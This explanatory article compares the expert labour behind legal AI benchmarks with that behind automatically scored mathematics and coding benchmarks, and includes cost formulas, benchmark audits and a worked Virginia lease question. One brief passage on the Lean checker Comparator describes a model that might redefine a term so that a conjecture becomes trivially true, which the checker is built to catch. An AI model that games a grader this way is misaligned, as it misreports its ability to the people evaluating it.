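# Why expert-graded legal benchmarks are slower to build than automatically scored mathematics and coding evaluations

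## What does a benchmark consist of, and which parts take expert time?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a method of scoring answers, that people use to compare language models or track them over time. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024), in *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, describe each task as an input for the model paired with a desired output. A metric then combines all the comparisons between actual and desired outputs into a score. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the input is a word problem and the desired output is a number.

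Benchmarks of legal work take longer to build than benchmarks of mathematics and programming, mainly because they require more human labour. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often produce the task, score the answer, or both. For most legal work, lawyers have to write the task, state what a good answer contains and judge the result.

Building and maintaining a benchmark involves, in rough order, choosing tasks, writing them, deciding what counts as a good answer, scoring each model's answers, checking that the scores are valid, and replacing tasks that have leaked or become too easy. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) divides work on coding benchmarks into five phases, from design to public release.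 Neither has a separate stage for people to read and mark answers. That is reasonable for coding, where a program does the marking, but for legal benchmarks this stage can become the largest part of the work.

### Choosing and writing the tasks

A benchmark measures performance only on the tasks it contains. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *There is no free benchmark* that a legal benchmark made up only of summaries would not test drafting, legal reasoning or checking whether a precedent still holds. Even choosing the tasks therefore requires someone who knows what lawyers do day to day.

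Benchmark builders can draw coding tasks from the large amount of work that programmers have made public. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the coding benchmark SWE-bench takes each problem from a resolved issue in an open-source project, along with the code change that fixed it. Lawyers' files are mostly confidential, so attorneys who write tasks for legal benchmarks usually have to invent the facts of each case.

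For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the testing company Vals AI, practising attorneys wrote each question around a new set of facts. In one question, a Virginia haulage company picks out two refrigerated trailers, and a finance company buys them from the manufacturer and leases them to the haulier. The haulier receives a copy of the purchase agreement before it signs the lease, which makes the payments unconditional. The compressors then fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The task is to decide whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers. Only somebody who knows Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which the answer depends, would think to mention the copy of the purchase agreement. Under Article 2A, that detail helps to determine whether this is the kind of lease that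 obliges a business customer to pay regardless.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives a test for whether a task is finished: two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. Drozdov and colleagues applied much the same rule, keeping only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. They acknowledge that this excludes strategy, client counselling, negotiation and drafting choices with no single correct answer, which make up a good part of the work clients pay lawyers to do.

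### Fixing what counts as a good answer

A *verifiable task* is one where a program can decide whether an answer is correct. For example, a program can check an answer to "How many prime numbers are there below 100?" by comparing it with 25. *Programmatic scoring* means scoring with code that runs without human or model judgment. In programming, the scoring code is usually a set of unit tests, which run the submitted program and check what it does. In formal mathematics, it can be a proof checker, which verifies each step of a proof.

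Some legal tasks can also be scored automatically. In a *closed format* (multiple choice, classification or extraction), the builders list every acceptable answer in advance, as with the question "Does this clause choose the law that governs the contract, yes or no?" A lawyer still has to supply the correct label, so a closed format saves grading time but little writing time.

Most legal work ends in an *open-text answer*, such as a memo advising the haulier about its trailers. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, defines an open-text answer as free prose that applies law to facts, where no answer key can list every acceptable text. Benchmark builders therefore need another standard to grade against.

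One is a *reference answer*, which an expert writes and graders compare other answers against. For the trailer question, it is an attorney's own advice, with the authorities that support it. The counterpart in programming is a human programmer's repair, but scoring depends on it less. Anthropic recommends keeping a working solution to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders function. Unit tests do the scoring, and a repair that looks nothing like the original can pass them. When a legal memo differs from the reference answer, somebody has to judge whether the difference matters.

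A *rubric* breaks the standard into a list of criteria, usually written for one task. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers: "Executive Summary includes total contract value of \$43.2 million", with a note to mark it pass or fail. Someone without legal training can check that criterion, but deciding to include it took legal training. Many criteria in other rubrics require a particular interpretation of a statute or the authority that controls the point.

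Benchmarks can combine a rubric's criteria into a score in different ways. Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth three points, two points and one point, and a memo misses only the last. Under *weighted scoring*, the memo earns five sixths of the credit. Under *all-pass scoring*, it counts as wrong because it must meet every criterion. Drozdov and colleagues use all-pass scoring as their main measure because one missed exception can change the legal conclusion. SWE-bench likewise counts a repair only if all the tests pass. All-pass scoring makes a rubric harder to draft, since a single superfluous criterion can fail a sound memo. The attorneys who wrote Legal Research Bench therefore had to make sure that each criterion was necessary and that together they were sufficient.

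### Scoring each model's answers

The work described so far happens once per task, but scoring has to be repeated for every model. Guha and colleagues consider the most rigorous method to be having subject-matter experts compare each response with the correct answer by hand, and they see the expense as its biggest drawback. That expense recurs because developers update their models often, and results for an old version lose relevance when a new one replaces it.

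Graders can also judge answers without a rubric. In a *pairwise comparison*, a grader sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. For example, the task might be to redraft an indemnification clause to favour the client, and the grader would choose between two redrafts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on the same legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*. They note that comparison is attractive when quality is hard to define beforehand, as with persuasive force or strategic judgment. The drawback is that a preference gives others little to reuse or audit.

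A language model can also grade answers, and is then called an *LLM judge*. It might receive the trailer question, the rubric and a memo, and return a pass or fail on each criterion. Drozdov and colleagues use an LLM judge for every score they report. Anthropic lists flexibility and scale among the strengths of such graders, and the need to calibrate them against human graders among their weaknesses.

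### Checking that the scores are valid

Calibration needs a human standard, and human graders differ. *Inter-rater agreement* is how far independent graders give the same answer the same mark. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two attorneys each pass nine criteria in ten. Even if they handed out those marks at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

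kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means that the graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and one means that they always agree. To validate their judge, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark a sample of answers criterion by criterion, then compared three candidate models with the majority verdict. This checking takes expert time and adds no tasks or scores, but it gives grounds for trusting the scores.

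Graders can agree perfectly on the scores for a test that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. For instance, multiple-choice questions on contract law might measure knowledge of the rules well but barely measure the ability to draft a contract.

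Programmatic scoring does not remove this work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a successor to SWE-bench. The benchmark's grading took no human time, but checking it took a fair amount, because five experienced software engineers reviewed each task that an automatic screen had flagged. They looked for tests that reject correct programs, tests that accept incomplete ones, and instructions that omit what the tests require.

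### Replacing tasks that have leaked or become too easy

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, which means a high score may reflect memorization. A bar exam question published online with a sample answer could easily end up in that data. In programming, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench tasks.

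Benchmark developers usually protect their tasks by keeping them secret. Vals AI published five of its questions and held back the rest. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions, but according to Guha, Zhang and colleagues, an organisation that releases its benchmark cannot reuse it and has to pay for a new one.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. HumanEval, a once-standard set of programming exercises, is a well-known example. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions for saturation: the leading models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores approach the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. In that case, every model may be failing the same hard questions, and a better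 model could still score higher.

The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to one when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to zero when it is large. Because the index uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, it does not show by itself whether scores have saturated or stagnated.

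By this measure, nearly half of the sixty benchmarks in the sample were saturated. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more tasks mean a smaller standard error and hence a larger R. Still, small benchmarks do have trouble separating models that are close together, which is a problem for law if lawyers' time keeps a benchmark small. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Expert-curated benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

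Legal tasks can also become outdated when the law changes. Drozdov and colleagues attach a date to questions where that might happen and tell the model to answer as of that date. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that builders number the versions of a benchmark and plan for its retirement when they create it. With either measure, somebody still has to write the replacement tasks.

### Adding up the expert hours

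A simple formula puts these costs together:

**expert hours = N × a + N × M × k × g + v**

N is the number of tasks, and a is the expert hours needed to write one, including its reference answer, rubric and any review by a second expert. M is the number of models tested, k is the number of graders who mark each answer, and g is the hours one grader spends on one answer. The last term, v, is the time experts spend on validation.

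The first product, N × a, is the time that builders spend once on each task, while the second grows with each model tested. In a hypothetical benchmark with 100 tasks, ten models and three graders per answer, lawyers must complete 3,000 gradings, and an eleventh model adds 300 more. Replacement tasks increase N, so they require more writing and grading.

Programmatic scoring sets g to zero, which removes the middle term however many models are tested. Automatic generation reduces a almost to zero, but a person still has to design the generator and inspect its output. A benchmark that uses both is left with v and can grow to thousands of tasks with hardly any more expert time.

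An LLM judge also brings the human g close to zero, but it raises a, because experts must write rubrics explicit enough for a model to apply, and v, because they must compare the judge's marks with their own. Yang and colleagues observe that rubrics are costly to create and that people often assume they are then easy to apply across systems. The time saved depends on that assumption holding. If a judge agrees with lawyers on answers from today's models but not on those from the next generation, the lawyers will have to do more work.

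The formula is also rough in other ways. It does not quite fit pairwise comparison, because M models form M × (M − 1) / 2 possible pairs on each task and a benchmark may use only some of them. It counts every expert hour equally, though a tax specialist may be far harder to find than a law student. It also measures only hours, while delay also depends on how many suitable experts are free at once and, in law, on who can afford them.

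Still, it makes the comparison between fields more precise. Mathematics and programming have ways to bring a and g close to zero for a large share of their tasks. The question for law is which terms are large, why, and which can be reduced without changing what the benchmark measures.

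## How do mathematics and coding evaluations generate and score tasks by program?

Benchmarks in mathematics and programming can save expert time on scoring answers, on producing tasks, or on both. Many do only one of these.

### Matching a final answer

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, tests models on newly published mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's original scoring method. Each model had to put its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. A parser then turned the answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and SymPy checked whether that expression was equivalent to the one in the answer key.

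Suppose the answer key says 1/√2 and a model answers √2/2. A program that compared the two character by character would mark the answer wrong. SymPy can subtract one expression from the other and simplify the difference to zero, which shows that they are equal. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, hardly needs this step because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

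Reading a model's final answer can be harder than comparing it with the correct one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the box. In a 30-problem contest, misreading a model's answers to one problem can lower its score by more than three percentage points, so MathArena asked models to restate badly formatted answers and had an LLM judge repeat the comparison. A person then checked every case where the judge and the parser disagreed, which was fewer than 1% of answers.

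MathArena's parser became brittle as the problems got harder, and in August 2026 the project replaced it with an LLM judge. On all earlier editions of ArXivMath, MathArena's benchmark of research questions, the judge's verdict matched the correct label for 99.65% of responses. This scoring is no longer strictly programmatic, but the judge's task is easy because it is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer is equivalent.

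Answer matching does not check the reasoning, and Balunovic and colleagues warn that a model may reach the right number by recognising a pattern or trying every possibility. The method also works only for problems with a single final answer, which excludes the proofs that make up much of mathematics.

### Running tests on submitted code

A unit test for a program that sorts a list might supply the input 3, 1, 2 and require the output 1, 2, 3. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) has an average of 17 such tests for each programming-contest problem, and a program must pass them all.

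In each *SWE-bench* task (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the model receives a description of a problem and a copy of a whole software project's code. It returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. The other set already passes and should continue to pass, to catch repairs that break something else. A task has about nine tests of the repair on average and a median of 51 tests of existing behaviour. The patch must pass every test, but it need not resemble the original repair.

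### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and show that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to score models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. Open problems have no answer key, but Lean can check a proof without one.

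A checker called Comparator requires the statement in the model's submission to be identical to a trusted copy of the conjecture. It also compares every definition that the statement depends on, because a model could otherwise redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. It then checks the proof's axioms and rejects any submission that relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a gap in an unfinished proof. Finally, it replays the whole proof through the kernel, ignoring the result reported by the model's own copy of Lean.

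If a proof passes Lean's check, nobody has to read it to know that it is correct. But Lean can also verify a proof of the wrong statement, so someone who knows the mathematics has to read the Lean version of the conjecture and confirm that it matches the original problem.

### Mining code repositories

Scoring by program is of little use without tasks to score. In programming, the largest source is GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in *repositories*. Users report bugs and request features there in *issues*, and programmers propose changes in *pull requests*, which a project's maintainers can merge into the code. Jimenez and colleagues turned this archive into SWE-bench in 2023, in four steps:

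1. Collect about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. Keep the merged ones that resolve an issue and change the project's test files, a sign that the programmer added a check for the repair.
3. Rebuild the project as it stood before the repair, along with the other software it needs, and run the new tests with and without the repair.
4. Keep the task if at least one test goes from failing to passing and no installation or runtime errors occur.

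This left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty. Programmers had already written every problem, solution and test as part of their own work. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Rebuilding old versions of software took people the most work, since each version may need different supporting packages. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the project's installation files, write up to three sets of instructions, and revise them when an error occurs. The instructions worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories, but the pipeline can discard the failures because it has thousands of projects to choose from. It started with about 450,000 pull requests, filtered them to 153,400 candidates and ended with 21,336 working tasks.

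Later pipelines have extended the method to other programming languages. *SWE-Factory* (2025) built 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average cost of \$0.045 each. Its case study also identified tasks to avoid, in which the tests call a function that the repair introduces. These tests cannot start before the repair, so they appear to go from failing to passing, but a model that solves the problem in another way can still fail them. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, filtered without manual verification, and more than 120,000 further tasks from pull requests with no linked issue.

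Automatic filtering can confirm that the original repair passes a task's tests, but not that other correct repairs would. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on labels from human engineers to predict whether a task's tests were fair. It was right 67% of the time, only a modest improvement on the 56% it would have achieved by always choosing the more common label. Developers mainly use these large collections to train models. For the benchmark itself, Badertdinov and colleagues selected just 294 tasks.

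### Harvesting new contest problems

Programming contests supply problems that thousands of people have already attempted, so competitors tend to expose unclear wording and mistakes. For LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues wrote programs that collected 511 problems from three contest websites, covering May 2023 to May 2024. They recorded each contest's date and tested models on problems newer than the models' training data. One DeepSeek model did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on older ones, which suggests that its training data included some of the older problems.

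When the websites did not publish their tests, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generated inputs suited to each problem. They left out problems with several correct answers because a simple comparison of outputs could not grade them. The scoring method therefore partly determines what a benchmark covers, even in programming.

MathArena did the same with mathematics contests. Its staff copied each new set of problems, checked the text for errors, ran the models, and typically published scores within hours or a few days of the contest. Testing more than 50 models on 162 problems cost about \$2,000 in fees to model providers. The cost was low partly because contest organisers had already written the problems for human competitors and checked that they were original.

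As models improved, fewer contests were hard enough to test them. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. MathArena has retired both contests and now takes questions from new research papers. Mathematicians post thousands of these papers online each month.

For ArXivMath, a language model reads the abstracts of recent papers and discards about 95% of them. It then writes a question from the full text of each remaining paper. A further check removes questions that have missing assumptions or wording that gives away the answer, and a human reviewer examines all the remaining questions. One question from August 2026 asks for the largest possible surface area of a certain set on the unit sphere, which a paper had just established.

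One edition costs about \$100 in model calls and takes a day of human review. The August edition had 57 questions, so each took under \$2 in model calls and, assuming an eight-hour day, about eight minutes of review. The experts made their main contribution earlier, by proving the results. The project still skipped its July edition because it lacked the money to create and run it.

### Generating tasks from rules

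A procedural generator needs no archive at all. It is a program that makes up a question and computes the answer. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, published a library of more than 100 generators, each with a program that checks answers. One family of tasks asks how many legs a group of animals has. A simple version could work like this:

1. The programmer enters a table of animals and their legs: spider 8, cat 4, hen 2, and so on.
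2. The program picks three animals at random and a number from 1 to 10 for each.
3. It fills in a template: "How many legs do 3 spiders, 2 cats and 5 hens have altogether?"
4. It calculates 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 42 and stores the result as the key.
5. It compares the model's answer with 42.

With 20 animals in the table, there are 1,140 ways to choose three and 1,000 ways to choose their numbers, so this short program can produce 1.14 million different questions. Using five animals instead of three raises the total to about 1.55 billion and makes each question longer. Testers can draw new questions whenever they suspect contamination and raise the difficulty when scores get too high. Stojanovski and colleagues found that most models did notably worse on the harder settings. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the stronger models they tested in 2025, scored 63.5% on them.

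Some generated tasks have many correct answers. In a number puzzle where the player must combine given numbers to reach a target, a program can check whether the model's expression uses those numbers and equals the target. It does not need a list of every expression that works.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trains models on 40 of the library's tasks, including leg counting and small sudokus. *ArgGYM* (2026) applies the library's approach to defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. Its program generates a set of arguments, checks that they require the intended kind of reasoning, and uses a symbolic engine to determine which arguments succeed.

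Every generator depends on someone knowing a procedure that computes or checks the answer. This makes the tasks easy to produce and their answer keys reliable, but it also limits what the tasks measure, and some, such as counting legs, test skills that few people need from a model.

### Putting bugs into working code

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks by adding bugs to real software projects that already work, whereas SWE-bench starts from an old repair and rebuilds the project around it. In one SWE-smith method, a language model introduces a mistake into a function. Another makes random edits, such as deleting a condition or changing an operator. Others reverse an old pull request or combine several small bugs.

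SWE-smith runs a project's existing tests after each change to the code. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the change becomes a task. A solution must exist because the original code passed that test. A language model can then write a bug report from the change, one of the failing tests and the error output.

Some methods of creating bugs fail more often than others. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues asked a model directly for a bug, 56% of its attempts broke a test, at an average cost of 0.38 cents per attempt. They also had it rewrite a function from its description, hoping it would make a mistake, and 35% of those attempts broke a test, at 3.93 cents each. Random edits broke a test 40% of the time and cost almost nothing.

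The process produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for \$1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time, or less than three cents and one and a half seconds of human labour per task. Confirming how to install each project took roughly seven minutes of human work, and writing a program to read its test results took another minute. The \$1,360 includes bug reports for only about 10,000 tasks. Reports for the rest, at 2.54 cents each, would add around \$1,000.

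Artificial bugs may differ from the ones programmers actually make. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make them more realistic by using historical repairs, in reverse, to learn how to introduce bugs. In comparisons with SWE-smith, its two versions produced the more realistic bug in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a modest improvement over the 50% that would indicate a tie.

### Wrong keys and faulty tests

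Automatically scored benchmarks can still take a lot of human work to create. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. *First Proof* (2026) notes that each answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, so a program can grade it. More than 60 mathematicians contributed the problems, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog.

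Epoch AI's 2026 audit of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of the problems across the benchmark's four difficulty tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Digital Applied reports that 135 problems were corrected and twelve removed. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed much the same, which suggests that the old version had been marking correct answers wrong. Errors in the answer key are easy to overlook on a benchmark this hard because people expect the models to fail.

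Programs that check more complicated answers can be wrong too. A related Epoch AI benchmark uses unsolved problems, each with its own checking program, whose solutions would be concrete objects such as graphs or polynomials. Adamczewski and Bloom report that its developers removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. The developers also estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form.

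Coding tests have caused even more trouble. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500. In 2026 the company audited 138 of these, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4%. OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 of the 500 reviewed tasks were faulty, which is at least 16% of the set.

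In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One task involved a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored the types programmers had declared. The original programmer fixed this with a new function called get_annotation, which the tests imported by name even though the task description never mentioned it. A model that corrected the diagrams in another way would fail before the tests could run, which is the problem that *SWE-Factory* describes.

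A further 18.8% tested for features that the task description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The task description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three. The programmers had written these tests to check their own changes, often after long discussions with colleagues, and had no reason to make them fair to someone who had only the task description.

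OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. An automatic screen flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that score came from flawed tasks. One likely reason is that some tests accept incomplete repairs. The engineers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%, so the automatic audit may have missed many cases.

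Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. Suppose one task in ten is faulty and no model can pass it. Faults then account for 18% of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound tasks (0.10 out of 0.55), but 53% for a model that solves 90% of them (0.10 out of 0.19). Errors that made little difference when a benchmark was new can later determine how leading models compare, so checking the tasks once at launch is not enough.

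### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in prose and symbols, and neither SymPy nor a unit test can check such proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests models on unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions from four AI systems. Two or three referees read each submission, so ten problems required between 78 and 117 reports. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the organisers would have to repeat this effort for every new system. At the same rate, testing 50 systems would take about 1,000 to 1,500 reports.

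Unlike a checker, the referees assessed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and they could ask for minor revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Their verdicts were more informative than a pass or fail, but more subjective.

MathArena has tried to reduce the human work in grading proofs. For its earlier proof contests, experts wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them graded every proof independently. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a language model drafted the schemes and three models graded the proofs. When the three marks were close, the lowest one counted, because the team had found that model judges were too generous. When the marks were further apart, the models saw one another's assessments and graded the proof again.

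People then reviewed every solution. The jury was very accurate, but individual judges varied. Human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%. GPT-5.4 gave them the same mark, Claude Opus 4.6 itself gave 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave 66.1%. The team also had to revise most of the drafted marking schemes substantially, and small wording problems often misled the judges. The human reviewers were not fully independent of the jury, because they assumed it had found all the relevant errors in two geometry problems with pages of algebra.

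Another MathArena benchmark, BrokenArXiv, avoids most of the difficulty by having models try to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to classify each response as a claimed proof, an admission of failure or a recognition that the statement is false. An LLM judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 sampled responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

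Lean removes the grading problem completely, but its scores combine mathematical ability with skill at formalisation. A model may find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean, especially if Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, lacks results that the argument needs. MathArena updates its Lean benchmark, ArXivLean, only every three months because translating theorems into Lean is expensive. A reviewer with Lean experience compares each statement with its source and keeps only those whose proofs are reasonable to formalise.

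Choosing the problems also takes judgment. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected the conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős from 652 open ones by interest and difficulty, a selection he calls "very personal and subjective". Most of the Lean statements already existed in a public library, but he had to check the 18 new ones that a program had translated. Lean certified the models' proofs, but Bloom wrote informal summaries so that other mathematicians could follow the ideas.

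### Where these benchmarks stood in 2026

Scores on some of these benchmarks rose quickly. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 Pro then set a record of 31%, as Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports. By mid-year, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections make the scores hard to compare exactly, but they cannot explain most of the rise.

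OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which raised the possibility of contamination. But access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.2 Pro, which in the record run solved 18% of those problems and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

New benchmarks have replaced some of the old ones. *SWE-sweep* (2026), for instance, tests whether agents can find and fix 4,068 bugs in 100 repositories on their own. The best model it lists, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them.

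| Benchmark | Method of scoring | Highest score reported | Status in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME and Harvard-MIT contests, 2026 | Answer matching | 97% on each | Saturated; retired by MathArena | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| ArXivMath, October edition | Answer matching by LLM judge | 90.4% | Active; new edition most months | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| ArXivLean, September edition | Lean | 47.2% | Active | Dekoninck and colleagues |
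| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Answer matching | 88% | Corrected; little room left at the top | The Decoder |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean | 3% | New | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | 80.9% | OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Pro | Unit tests | 80.3% | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation | OpenAI |
| SWE-sweep | Unit tests | 4.7% | New | *SWE-sweep* |

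Several of these benchmarks became too easy or lost their users' trust within about two years, despite automatic scoring. But automatic scoring has made them quicker to replace, because developers of a new benchmark can reuse the same kinds of tests, parsers and proof checkers and do not have to recruit graders.

### Which expert hours remain

When a program scores the answers, testing another model requires computing time but no expert grading. The computing can still be expensive. A budget of \$300 for each of the 68 Erdős conjectures comes to about \$20,000 per model. Natural-language proofs still need expert grading unless an LLM judge grades them instead.

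The writing time per task, a, depends on where the tasks come from. It is almost zero for procedural generators and inserted bugs, and a few minutes for ArXivMath. FrontierMath saves no writing time, because mathematicians have to write each problem. Benchmark builders can quickly turn GitHub issues, contest problems and research papers into tasks because other experts have already done the work and published it in a form that a program can use. In a field without such a supply, benchmark builders would have to do that work themselves.

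Every case still requires validation, v, because someone has to compare each Lean statement with the original conjecture and check which correct programs a set of unit tests would reject. This can take a lot of time. The original review of SWE-bench Verified required 5,097 individual assessments, and the later audit required at least 828 more.

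## Why can a program not score most legal work?

The trailer question from Legal Research Bench shows how much of a legal memo a program could check, and how much it could not.

### The trailer question, step by step

The haulage company's lease on the two defective trailers comes to \$264,000 over 60 months, and the bankrupt manufacturer will not honour its warranty. Drozdov and colleagues publish one language model's full answer on Vals AI's website. It concludes that the haulier cannot stop paying and that the finance company is not responsible for the defects, for these reasons:

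1. The contract is a finance lease. The finance company did not select, make or supply the trailers, it bought them in connection with the lease, and the haulier received the purchase agreement before signing.
2. It is not a consumer lease, because the haulier is a company that leased the trailers for its business.
3. In a finance lease of this kind, the promise to pay becomes irrevocable once the customer accepts the goods, under section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code. The haulier had accepted the trailers.
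4. The finance company gave no warranty of its own, and the warranties that the law adds to other leases do not apply to finance leases. The haulier's claim is against the bankrupt manufacturer.

Code could compare the two conclusions with a key, although a model guessing at random would get both right one time in four. Code could also look up section 8.2A-407, test whether the links open and confirm that any quoted words appear in the statute.

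Suppose a trainee concludes "no" twice, cites section 8.2A-407, and reasons that the contract must be a finance lease because it calls the payments "absolute and unconditional". The trainee passes all those checks, but the reasoning is wrong because that wording is not part of the test for a finance lease. The same mistake could hurt a later client whose contract has the same clause but whose finance company chose the trailers itself.

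Omissions are even harder for code to find. A program could search for "proof of claim" to check whether a memo advises the haulier to claim in the bankruptcy, but it would wrongly report an omission if the memo recommended "filing with the trustee" instead. Someone also has to decide whether leaving out that advice matters.

Drozdov and colleagues graded answers to this question against 12 criteria, and three models failed in different ways. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited no authority, and a program could easily detect the lack of citations. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the rubric's points. A grader had to read the last two answers to find what was missing.

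### Several defensible answers

The trailer question is easy to grade compared with most legal questions, because the benchmark includes only questions on which attorneys can agree. Many legal questions have more than one defensible answer.

A program can score a task that has many good answers if those answers share a result it can check. Programs that sort a list in different ways can all pass the same test because their output is the same. Two good legal memos may have no such result in common, and can even reach opposite conclusions.

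Under German examination law, Nagl explains, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. They may still give a weak argument fewer points than a strong one. An examiner therefore has to judge the argument and cannot just check the conclusion against a list of accepted ones.

Alternative answers also make scores harder to calculate. Nagl gives an example in which question A is worth four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has nothing to write about B. Marking that candidate out of ten would penalize a legitimate answer, but marking out of four would give full credit for less work, so the examiner has to decide what is fair.

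If the candidate gets A wrong, the examiner must not penalise that mistake again in the steps that follow from it, but must still penalise any new mistake in those steps. The examiner therefore has to work out which parts of the answer depend on which.

Legal practice allows even more freedom than an exam. There is no single correct way to write a court filing, since reasonable lawyers can choose different strategies (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, 2024).

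Benchmark builders sometimes remove examples on which experts disagree. Guha and colleagues explain that in law, this removes the most complex and interesting cases. For example, when the task is to judge whether a claim is likely to succeed, frivolous claims and obvious winners have clear answers, but equally competent lawyers can disagree about the claims in between.

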